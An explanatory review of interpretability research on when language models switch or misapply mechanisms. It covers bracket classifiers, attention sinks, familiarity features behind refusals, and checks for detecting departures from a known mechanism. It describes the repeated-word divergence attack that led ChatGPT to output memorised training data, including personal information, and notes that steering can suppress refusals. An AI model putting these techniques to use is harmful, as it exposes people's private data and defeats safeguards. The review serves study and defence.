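Eighteen models formed a separate cluster. On unfamiliar strings, they followed the first-symbol rule, calling a string valid if it began with an opening bracket and invalid otherwise. All 18 were one-layer models trained without weight decay, and they made up 60% of such models. Every one-layer model trained with weight decay followed the counting rule.

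Checking whether the first symbol is an opening bracket is a useful heuristic early in training. Every valid string starts with one, so the heuristic correctly classifies all the valid training strings and about half the invalid ones, for 75% accuracy overall. The finished models scored at least 99% on familiar strings, so they cannot have relied on this heuristic alone for those strings.

Li and colleagues propose that these models contain a *vestigial circuit*, a mechanism that was useful early in training but is no longer needed. On this account, the first-symbol circuit is dormant on familiar strings because the model learned to suppress it, but the suppression fails on unfamiliar ones. Two observations support this. Many one-layer models that ended up with the counting rule seemed to pass through a first-symbol phase during training, and the cluster appeared only without weight decay,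 which tends to remove circuits that no longer help.

This is the clearest case so far of a different rule taking over where the usual one no longer applies. The model that averages brackets makes mistakes by following its usual rule, whereas these classifiers' answers on unfamiliar strings match a heuristic that would fail on their own training data.

The evidence for a switch is indirect, however, because Li and colleagues inferred the dormant circuit from the models' answers and did not isolate it. The models would give the same answers if they used a single combined rule that calls a string valid only if the totals are equal *and* the first symbol is an opening bracket. This rule gets every training string right, and because the unfamiliar strings all have equal totals, only the first symbol affects its answers on them. Either way, the models have a check that is unnecessary for familiar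 strings but determines the answer for unfamiliar ones. If they use the combined rule, though, nothing switches on or off, so a monitor for changes of mechanism would detect none.

### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's behaviour on familiar strings reveals which rule it will apply to unfamiliar ones. Both rules give the same answers on familiar strings, so they looked at attention instead. They examined how strongly each head attended to each bracket from the end-of-string token, where the classifiers output their prediction.

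Li and colleagues looked for heads that distinguish the positions where the nesting rule fails. In the familiar string `()))`, the running total goes 1, 0, −1, −2, so the third and fourth brackets are *violations*. A head tracks violations in this string if it gives both of them more attention than the first two brackets, or gives both less. They call a head *hierarchical* if it does this in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. The counting rule depends only on the totals, not on where violations occur.

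Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with at least one hierarchical head went on to call most of the unfamiliar strings invalid, as the nesting rule requires. But only 68% of the models that did this had a hierarchical head, so looking for one would miss many of them. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads, which fits their failure to learn nesting.

The 96% is partly because two-layer models tended towards nesting anyway. A stricter test is whether knowing about the heads improves on predictions made from the training settings alone. Li and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared three predictors: the presence of a hierarchical head, general attention statistics that did not refer to violations, and the training settings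 alone.

| Predictor | Score on new models with familiar settings | Score on new combinations of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers had already seen models with the same settings, the settings alone were the best guide to a model's overall rule. For new combinations of settings, they were almost useless, while the attention patterns still helped. The general statistics did slightly better than the hierarchical heads, so a lot of the useful information does not depend on knowing what a violation is. Predicting individual errors is a separate problem, which these scores do not measure.

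### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues tested whether hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. They forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens, which erased any tracking of violations, and measured how the models' answers changed.

The result depended on the type of head. *Violation-detecting* heads always attend more to violations. In models with these heads, the ablation made the answers to unfamiliar strings less consistent with the nesting rule, as expected if the heads help to apply it. *Sign-matching* heads, which were far more common, attend more to violations if the last position is a violation, as in `()))`, and more to the other positions if it isn't. All the unfamiliar strings end with equal totals, so on these strings sign-matching heads normally attend more to positions without violations. In models with sign-matching heads,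 the ablation made the answers more consistent with nesting, so the heads interfered with the rule even though their presence was a sign that a model would follow it.

Li and colleagues got the same result when they ablated one head at a time and when they substituted average attention patterns. They suggest that sign-matching heads either are a by-product of learning nesting or malfunction on unfamiliar strings. These heads are probably not leftovers from early training, because they were more common in models trained with weight decay.

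The interference appeared only when the researchers classified the heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they used familiar strings instead, as they had for the predictions, ablating either type tended to weaken nesting. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on unfamiliar ones, so the two classifications group some heads differently.

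Ablation on familiar strings would have revealed little of this, because it lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. The effects on unfamiliar strings were large, and across the models the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the damage on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. A component that looks unimportant in ordinary tests may therefore matter a great deal for edge cases.

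Ordinary language models also contain components that work against the right answer. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied why models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters make mistakes with closing brackets in code. They found that many heads and neurons promote answers independently. Some are right across a wide range of inputs, others are unreliable, and errors occur when the unreliable ones outweigh the rest. Strengthening the reliable components, a method called RASteer, raised the accuracy of some models from 0% to around 100% without harming their general coding ability. Unlike the one-layer addition model, these models already had the components they needed.

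### The same test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the prediction experiment with 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. English does this by moving an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always in the main clause, so a model could learn to move either "the first auxiliary" or "the main auxiliary". The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

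All 79 models had the same design and were perfect on familiar sentences. In 59 of them, at least one head in the first three layers attended substantially to the main auxiliary just before the model wrote the question. Of these 59 models, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary in unfamiliar sentences, as the correct rule requires. Of all the models that mostly followed the correct rule, 85% had such a head. These percentages imply that about 45 of the 59 models with the head mostly followed the rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. The head therefore helps predict which rule a model will follow, but it is much less reliable than the hierarchical heads were for brackets.

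Ablating these heads changed the models' accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. Here the heads neither carried out the rule nor interfered with it. Li and colleagues could still use them for prediction because they had dozens of comparable models and knew in advance which two rules to look for. They expect both conditions will be hard to meet for larger models trained on ordinary text.

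## Misfiring detectors: repeated words, familiar names and the output of stored text

Some parts of a language model work as detectors, which become active when the input has a certain property and which later layers respond to. A detector often picks up only a stand-in for the property that matters, though the two occur together in nearly all ordinary text. Several openly available models, for example, identify the start of a text by a signal that a long run of one word also produces. Some chat models decline questions about people unless the name is familiar, but a familiar name doesn't guarantee that they can answer correctly.

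### Repeating one word

In July 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT could not repeat a word indefinitely. When they asked gpt-3.5-turbo to repeat "poem" forever, it wrote the word several hundred times and then began writing unrelated text, which *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) calls *divergence*. Much of this text was nonsense, but some reproduced training data word for word.

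OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers merged four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte dataset and searched it for the model's output. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. They chose this threshold to rule out coincidence: news articles newer than the data shared no more than 25 tokens in a row with it, apart from direct quotations, and they doubled that length. Some of the output, such as an exact bitcoin address, could only have been stored, because no general rule can compute a random string. This fallback is memorisation in the strict sense, whereas the small addition and bracket models computed their wrong answers.

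With $200 worth of queries, Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. A later version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 passages for the same amount. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of the model's tokens belonged to copied passages, and repetition raised that rate about 150 times. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained personal information, such as phone numbers or email addresses, that also appeared in the web data.

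These figures describe a model from 2023. The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw that August and waited 90 days before publishing. By 2025, a patch had blocked this method, which had never worked on GPT-4. But Nasr and colleagues warn that the general problem of divergence remains.

Only words that form a single token made ChatGPT diverge, and repeating the most effective of these produced over 100 times as much training data as repeating the least effective. Nasr and colleagues measured this divergence in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model without conversational training, because OpenAI made its output probabilities available. After about 250 repetitions of a single-token word, the probability of another repetition dropped rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% after several thousand repetitions. They had no explanation for the difference.

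### Attention sinks

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced divergence in open models to how they treat the first token of a text. In many transformers, the first token receives far more attention than its content justifies. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*.

The usual explanation is that an attention head must divide its attention over the tokens it can read, in shares that add up to 1, so it has to put its attention somewhere even when it has nothing useful to retrieve. The bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model used a fixed sink that contributed nothing, while an ordinary transformer usually learns to use the first token for this purpose. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, identifies sinks as tokens that attract extremely high attention and carry little information. One criterion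 it describes counts a token as a sink only if its total attention is about 1,000 times the average.

Sinks matter a lot to a model's fluency. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how Xiao and colleagues discovered this while trying to process long texts efficiently. They kept only the most recent tokens in memory, which worked until the first few tokens of the text dropped out. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, then jumped by orders of magnitude. Keeping the first four tokens as well brought it back to normal. Researchers still disagree about what a sink does. It may only absorb unused attention, or the model may also store information there and retrieve it later.

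Yona and colleagues found that the models create a sink in two stages:

1. **Marking.** The first attention layer changes the first token's vector so that it is clearly separate from the vectors of later tokens.
2. **Amplification.** One or two neurons in the second or third layer respond to this mark and add very large values to the vector. The enlarged vector then attracts attention in later layers.

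To find these *sink neurons*, the researchers looked for the neurons that added most to the residual stream at the start of a text. When they set the output of the top candidates to zero, the first token's vector shrank greatly, and so did the vectors of words repeated many times. This suggests that the same neurons respond to both.

### How a long run comes to look like a beginning

The failure occurs in the marking stage. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has no direct signal for a token's absolute position, so its first layer has to recognise the first token in some other way. How strongly a head attends to a position depends on how well the *query* vector from the current position matches that position's *key* vector. In the first layer of Llama 2, a token's query and its own key are nearly at right angles, so they match badly and the heads attend more to any other token than to the current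 one.

In this kind of transformer, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token must therefore give all its attention to itself, which produces the mark. In effect, the layer marks any token that has no different token before it, and in ordinary text only the first token meets that condition.

A long run of one word nearly fails it too. Suppose a prompt has $k$ tokens of instructions followed by $n$ copies of "poem". At the last copy, the attention layer takes an attention-weighted average of the vectors it reads from all the tokens. Every "poem" supplies the same vector in the first layer, because position affects only the queries and keys. Averaging over the copies therefore gives the same result as a single "poem", however a head divides its attention among them. Only the instructions change the result, and their share of the attention shrinks as the run grows.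 If attention were spread evenly, five instruction tokens would receive half of it with five copies of "poem", but only 1% with 495.

Yona and colleagues prove that in a one-layer transformer, the result of attention at the last copy differs from the result for a single "poem" by at most

$$\frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n},$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest vector involved and $\delta$ is a constant that depends on the model's weights. Doubling the number of copies halves this limit. They extend the theorem to transformers with any fixed number of layers. In words, as the run grows without limit, the model's vector for the last copy becomes the same as if that word were the whole text. Everything before the run stops mattering, including the instruction to repeat the word. The bracket model had a related weakness, since a long list diluted the average that it used in place of a count.

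The theorem doesn't specify how long the run has to be in practice. In Llama 2, after 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla", the output of the first attention layer was already close to its output for the word alone. The number of repetitions needed to create a false sink varied between models:

| Model | Repetitions needed | Sink neurons found | Their layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | 1 | Third |
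| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 | Second |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | Second |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 | Second |

This account would help explain why repeating a word of several tokens is safer. Each token in the run usually has a different token nearby to attend to, so the first layer can still detect that the token is not at the beginning.

*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found supporting evidence in two other models, Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, by comparing their internal values on natural text and on repeated tokens. The sink token stood out from its neighbours in natural text. When tokens were repeated, the differences between positions almost disappeared, and every position came to resemble a sink.

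The account has gaps even for Llama 2. Repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create sinks, and Yona and colleagues suspect that other factors are involved. The theorem implies that these words should also eventually resemble the start of a text, so the runs of repeated words may have been too short. The explanation of how the first layer recognises a first token applies only to Llama 2. The other models have similar sink neurons, but their first layers behave differently.

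### A patch to one neuron

Once Yona and colleagues knew which neurons responded, they could block the false signal without retraining the model. Their patch for Llama 2 reads the value of one sink neuron at the second token of the prompt, where it normally indicates "no sink". It then copies this value to every later position, including the tokens the model generates. The first token keeps its own value, so the model still has the sink it needs.

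The researchers tested whether the patch damaged other abilities by running three models on five standard tests. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Test | What it covers | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | Endings of everyday scenes | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
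| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC | School science | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, which is fair for the two Llama models on most tests. But Mistral's scores fell on all five tests, by about 0.7 points on average, so the patch may slightly reduce its performance. The evidence that the patch prevents divergence is weaker than the evidence that it does little harm, because it consists of examples rather than a measured success rate.

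The diagnosis also showed that filtering out repeated words would not be enough, because other inputs can activate the same neurons. Patching the neurons covers those inputs too, but it doesn't give the first layer a better way to recognise the start of a text. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that long repetitions remain a vulnerability for transformers that attend only to earlier tokens. The patch suppresses the false alarm without removing its cause, whereas the one-layer addition model needed a new computation before it could handle long carries.

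### Why training data came out

A false sink may explain why a model stops repeating a word, but not why it then outputs its training data. Yona and colleagues list this as an open question. Their example is weak evidence of a leak. After 50 repetitions of "as", Pythia 12B wrote a passage about 3D printing that they matched to a web page in its training data. The passage paraphrases the page, so it would fail the test of 50 identical tokens, and a model could describe 3D printing in general terms without having stored that page.

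Models often diverge without leaking much stored text. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 open models in the later version of their work, and all of them diverged. But two Pythia models diverged into memorised text in less than 0.05% of cases, and Llama 65B in less than 0.14%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the tokens in its divergent text came from copied passages, which belonged to 23 documents. If false sinks cause divergence in the open models, they are evidently not enough to make a model output much stored text. Outside researchers cannot check whether ChatGPT has the same kind of sink neurons, because its weights are not public.

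The 2023 paper offers a partial explanation. Developers join many training documents with a special marker between them, and a model learns to ignore what came before the marker. Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long repetition has a similar effect. In Llama 7B, the last layer's query vectors for a repeated token quickly approached the query vector for the marker that begins a text. This fits the theorem, in which the run of repeated tokens makes everything before it irrelevant. A chat model that ignores the earlier conversation in this way might start a new document, as it did in its early training on web text.

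The text was still stored in the model. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and prompted the model with the beginning of each. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in only 3.5% of cases, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did so in 75%. Conversational training had apparently made the passages hard to extract but not removed them, so an ordinary test for memorisation would have missed most of them.

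When the researchers gave ChatGPT a small amount of further training in completing texts, the share of its tokens in copied passages also rose, from 0.08% to between 4.3% and 16.9%, depending on the training examples. This suggests that losing its conversational behaviour led ChatGPT to copy text, and that repetition was one way of causing that loss.

Even so, a return to early training does not explain how much memorised text ChatGPT output. It produced such text about three times as often after diverging as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did with ordinary prompts. If repetition had only turned ChatGPT back into a model that completes web text, the rates should have been similar. The comparison is rough, because the two models received different prompts and may have been trained differently. Nasr and colleagues also speculate that ChatGPT went through its training data many times, which increases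 memorisation. That could explain why it had memorised more text than the open models, but not why repeating particular words made it output so much of that text.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

The second detector concerns the information a model has about a person. Guessing makes sense for a model that has learned only to predict text. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". It had no information about anyone of that name, but a sentence like this normally ends with a sport. When they asked in a chat which sport he plays, the model apologised and wrote that it could find no definite record of such a sports figure. Refusals over missing information are separate from refusals of harmful requests.

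Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of features they call "can't answer". The chat format activates these features, so the model declines by default. Another group, which responds to unfamiliar names, strengthens them. For Michael Jordan, the basketball player, features that represent a known person or a known answer suppress both groups, and the model replies "Basketball". The model therefore answers when recognition of the name switches off the refusal. Nothing switches it off for Michael Batkin, so the model apologises.

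Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar signals in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They asked the models for facts about roughly 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They classed an item as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

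To find the signals, they used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express a model's internal values as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they calculated the share of known names on which it was active, $f_{\text{known}}$, and the share of unknown names, $f_{\text{unknown}}$. The score

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

is 1 for a feature that is active on every known name and on no unknown one. With the sign reversed, it finds features for unknown names. Ferrando and colleagues judged each feature by its worst score among the four types of item, so a feature that worked only for films would not do well.

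The best features were quite general and came from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on the film title "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented "20 Angry Men" and the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The researchers also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown names were active more often on these songs, and the features for known names less often.

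### Pushing the signal in both directions

To test whether these signals affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues added them artificially, a method called *steering*. If $x$ is the vector in the residual stream and $d$ is the direction of a feature, steering replaces $x$ with

$$x + \alpha d,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They did this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, at the last token of the name and the tokens that end the user's question. The features themselves came from the base model, before any chat training.

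On 100 questions about unknown items, strengthening the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of item. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent an answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown. Changing the model's weights so that no component could write the "unknown" signal sharply reduced refusals. The larger Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

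The removal experiment is more informative because it tests whether the signal is necessary for refusals, not just sufficient. The base model already had the signal, so chat training seems to have repurposed an existing detector.

The signal also influences fact lookup. Some attention heads in the later layers retrieve facts from the position of the name, and in Gemma 2 2B they attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the "known" feature increased it. A false signal of familiarity can therefore both weaken the refusal and increase these heads' attention to a name about which the model may not have stored the relevant facts.

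When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing these features for Michael Jordan sometimes made it reply with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, unlike in Gemma. They also had to push the features far beyond their natural levels to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

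Strong steering can also have erratic effects. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unfamiliar to the model, while increasing the steering strength. Without steering, it answered Berlin. At strengths of 200, 300 and 400, it declined to answer or reported finding no information. At 500, it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 600 it declined again.

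### A known name and an unknown fact

Lindsey and colleagues examined a mistake that Claude 3.5 Haiku made without any intervention. They asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a researcher who is less well known, it replied that it could not name one with confidence.

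The familiar-name features explain the difference. For Batson, the "known answer" features were inactive and the model declined to answer. For Karpathy, several of the features that had responded to Michael Jordan were active, although more weakly, and they suppressed the refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues turned these features down far enough, the model declined to answer.

The detector correctly identified Karpathy's name as familiar, but the error came from treating that familiarity as evidence that the model had learned a particular fact about him. Once the refusal was suppressed, the model chose a plausible answer based on what it had learned about his field. It had memorised the paper's title but guessed that Karpathy wrote it, so this fallback differs from ChatGPT's output of stored passages.

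The same gap exists in how Ferrando and colleagues sorted their items. They counted a player as known if the model got two facts right, even if it got the others wrong. A feature that separated known from unknown items perfectly would still be active on many questions the model could not answer.

### Attempts to reduce invented answers

If a weak refusal signal leads to invented answers, strengthening it might prevent some of them. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeated the published steering on 400 questions. The model abstained on 132 without steering and on 316 with it. It switched from answering to abstaining on 197 questions and from abstaining to answering on 13. The abstention rate rose for all four types of item, from 42 percentage points for songs to 52 for films.

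The same study found that the measured size of the effect depends on how researchers count refusals. Ferrando and colleagues had searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, and by that count the steered model abstained on 92% of the questions. Under the new scoring method, which checked whether a response really declined to answer, the figure was 79%. The effect is still large, but extra refusals help only when they replace wrong answers, and steering can also make a model withhold facts that it knows.

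A more selective approach is to let the model answer only when its internal familiarity signal is strong enough. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which studied such signals in Polish, warns that this *familiarity gating* leads to more refusals about little-known people and things. Users would lose some correct answers as a result. The study also found that steering could suppress refusals as easily as produce them, so anyone able to change a model's internal values could undo the safeguard. Gating would probably not have stopped the answer about Karpathy unless the threshold had been high enough to reject a name the model recognised.

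That case requires a signal about the particular answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, using only questions that it had tried to answer. They found a feature that tended to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones. It also responded to ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Its AUROC was only 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so a threshold strict enough to catch most invented answers would also block many correct ones.

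## Detecting that a model has left its usual mechanism

Researchers who know how a model normally solves a task can check whether it is handling a particular input the same way. An alternative is to look for a feature that tends to be active before errors, like the one Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2B, but such a feature may not predict errors on other kinds of question. Checking a particular input is a separate problem from predicting which rule a whole model will follow, as Li and colleagues did with brackets.

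### Transplanting a variable into known good runs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) call their version of this check *counterfactual simulation* in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. It starts from an internal variable that carries the solution. In the name task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, the variable is the position of the correct name. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is Mary, the first name mentioned, so the variable's value is "first".

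The researchers need to know where the model stores this variable. They use a method that learns a small set of directions $Q$ in the residual stream, chosen so that swapping only that part of the vector between two prompts changes the answer as the variable should. If $r_{\text{good}}$ is the vector from one prompt and $r_{\text{new}}$ the vector from another, the swap produces

$$r = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{good}} + Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{new}}.$$

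Everything outside those directions stays as it was in the first prompt.

Suppose the new prompt is "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a ball to". The answer is Tom, so the variable should be "second". The researchers copy its value into the model's run on the sentence about Mary and John, which the model is known to get right. If the new prompt produced a proper "second", the answer there should change from Mary to John. They repeat this with $k$ known good prompts and calculate how often the answer follows:

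$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i^{*}\right].$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer after the transplant into run $i$, $y_i^{*}$ is the answer that the copied value should produce, and the bracket equals 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. A low score suggests that the model did not compute the variable in its usual form, so it probably reached its answer to the new prompt another way. Another version uses the probability of the first few answer tokens, which helps when the answer is hard to extract from a longer text.

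Some failures would pass this check. On simple tasks, $y_i^{*}$ is the model's own answer to the new prompt, so the score measures whether the answer is stable. If a model applies its usual rule to an input the rule can't handle, its answer may still be perfectly stable. For example, the one-layer addition model would reproduce its wrong 0 for the thousands digit of 445 + 555 after a transplant.

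### Performance on unfamiliar prompts

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B Instruct with five tasks. Researchers understand the mechanism well for two of them, the name task and PriceTag, which asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. They know only part of the mechanism for the other three. RAVEL tests recall of facts, MMLU consists of exam questions, and UnlearnHP tests whether the model follows an instruction.

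For each task, the researchers also altered the prompts in two ways that left the right answer unchanged but made the model less accurate. For example, replacing the dollar sign in PriceTag with a lira sign lowered accuracy from 96% to 91%. They then used AUROC to measure how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones.

The table compares the methods on one alteration per task. The confidence score is the probability the model assigns to its own output. The ordinary probe is a classifier trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt.

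| Task | Alteration | Confidence score | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Name task | Different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL | Different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU | Added distraction | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP | Rephrased prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

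Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten altered sets and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Huang and colleagues found many internal features that predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but very few that still did so on unfamiliar ones. Those few were the features that influenced the model's answers.

The advantage was much smaller on familiar prompts. An ordinary probe did better on PriceTag (0.955 against 0.907) and UnlearnHP (0.940 against 0.919), and a confidence score did better on MMLU (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues point out that MMLU questions range from law to algebra and share little except their multiple-choice format, so the known mechanism covers only a small part of what the model does. On RAVEL, counterfactual simulation beat confidence scores on familiar prompts (0.924 against 0.836) and on both altered sets, which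 doesn't support their claim that tasks based mainly on memorised facts favour confidence scores.

The choice of variable matters too. Some variables in early layers strongly influenced the answer but did not predict well whether it was right, probably because the model computed them correctly even when its answer was wrong. For example, checking only the bridge in Wang, Yue and colleagues' two-step networks would have missed the networks' errors on isolated facts, which arose in a later step.

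### Value probing

Counterfactual simulation requires $k$ extra runs of the model for every input. *Value probing* uses the same internal variable but needs no transplants. The researchers train a classifier on known good prompts to recognise the variable's possible values, such as "first" and "second". For a new prompt, the score is the probability of the most likely value:

$$s = \max_i \, p_i(x).$$

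The score is high if the internal state clearly represents one of the values, and low if it lies near the boundary between two of them. An ordinary probe needs examples of wrong answers, but neither of these methods does, which helps when a model rarely makes mistakes.

Value probing was the less reliable of the two. On familiar RAVEL prompts it scored 0.603, the lowest of any method there. One likely weakness is that a linear classifier usually becomes more certain as a point moves away from the boundary, even if the point is far from anything in the known good runs. A strange internal state could therefore get a high score, whereas a transplant would test whether the rest of the model can use that state.

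### A database model that never saw the schema

*Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) argues that evaluations should test a model's mechanism as well as its answers. Its example is text-to-SQL, where a model turns an English request into a database query. A user might ask for the "url" from the "safekeeping copy" when the column is named "website" and the table is named "backup". The model can find the right names in the *schema*, the description of the database's tables and columns.

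The researchers trained two copies of a 33-million-parameter model, one with the schema in every example and one without it. The second copy had to learn which table and column names usually correspond to which words in a request. It still got 93.5% of the names right on new requests, compared with 99.1% for the copy with the schema, so it had learned something closer to a lookup table of synonyms than a memory of whole queries.

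For the mechanism check, the researchers made 100 pairs of prompts that differed only in one name in the schema. A model passed on a pair if it met three conditions:

- Changing the name altered its preference between the right and wrong names by more than a set amount.
- Copying in the internal values for the original name, at a single layer, restored at least 90% of that preference.
- The layer that worked was the one that worked most often for other pairs.

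The copy trained with the schema passed on 76 pairs, and the copy trained without it passed on 59. Habibi and colleagues conclude that their check detects a failure that accuracy does not reveal.

The check can't reliably identify the copy trained without the schema from a single input, because that copy passed more often than it failed. If the two copies were equally likely to be in use, a pass would come from the copy trained with the schema only 56% of the time. Ordinary accuracy also separated the copies when the researchers scored whole queries instead of names, with scores of 94.0% and 72.1%, a wider gap than the 17 percentage points in the mechanism check. Showing the schema to the copy that had never seen one cut its whole-query score to 10.4%, which is also a simple sign that it had not learned to use a schema.

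### One direction for recall and reasoning

These checks require a known mechanism for a particular task. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a signal that would work across tasks. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters questions that mainly need recall, such as the capital of the United States, and questions that mainly need reasoning, such as the value of (5 + 2) × 3. At each layer, they averaged the internal vectors at the last token of each question and subtracted one average from the other:

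$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{recall}}.$$

The component of a new question's vector along $r$ then serves as a measure of how much the model is reasoning. In Llama 3 8B, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each exam question required.

The researchers also edited the models' internal values, adding a multiple of $r$ for reasoning questions and subtracting one for recall questions. Scores rose by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points on PopQA, a test of factual recall, and by 0.8 to 4.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Gains on the reasoning questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, varied much more, from 0.9 to 15.5 points. Whoever makes the edit has to know in advance whether a question calls for reasoning or recall, and the researchers tuned the edit's strength on separate questions.

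A further experiment used GSM-Symbolic, which takes problems from GSM8K and changes the numbers and other details. Weakening the reasoning direction lowered the models' scores more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and weakening it slightly even raised their GSM8K scores a little. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly answered it from memory. This is evidence about GSM8K as a whole and doesn't identify which problems the models had memorised.

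They also collected 184 questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong and on which the direction disagreed with GPT-4o's rating. Shifting the internal values to match the rating corrected 21% of the answers. Because the model had failed all 184 questions, changing its answers could not have lowered the score. A fairer test would compare this result with that of a random shift of the same size.

The direction may partly reflect the subject matter of the questions. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 400 questions of similar length and found a single direction that perfectly separated mathematics problems from trivia questions. But a classifier given only the words in the questions reached an AUROC of 0.99, because the two kinds of question use different vocabulary. Hong and colleagues found that their direction worked across several subjects and in both English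 and Chinese, which suggests a more general signal.

Further training also changes the direction. Nabi compared the model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The two groups were still perfectly separable, but the cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Anyone using such a direction to monitor a model would need to recheck it whenever the model changes.

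### Steep and flat directions in the weights

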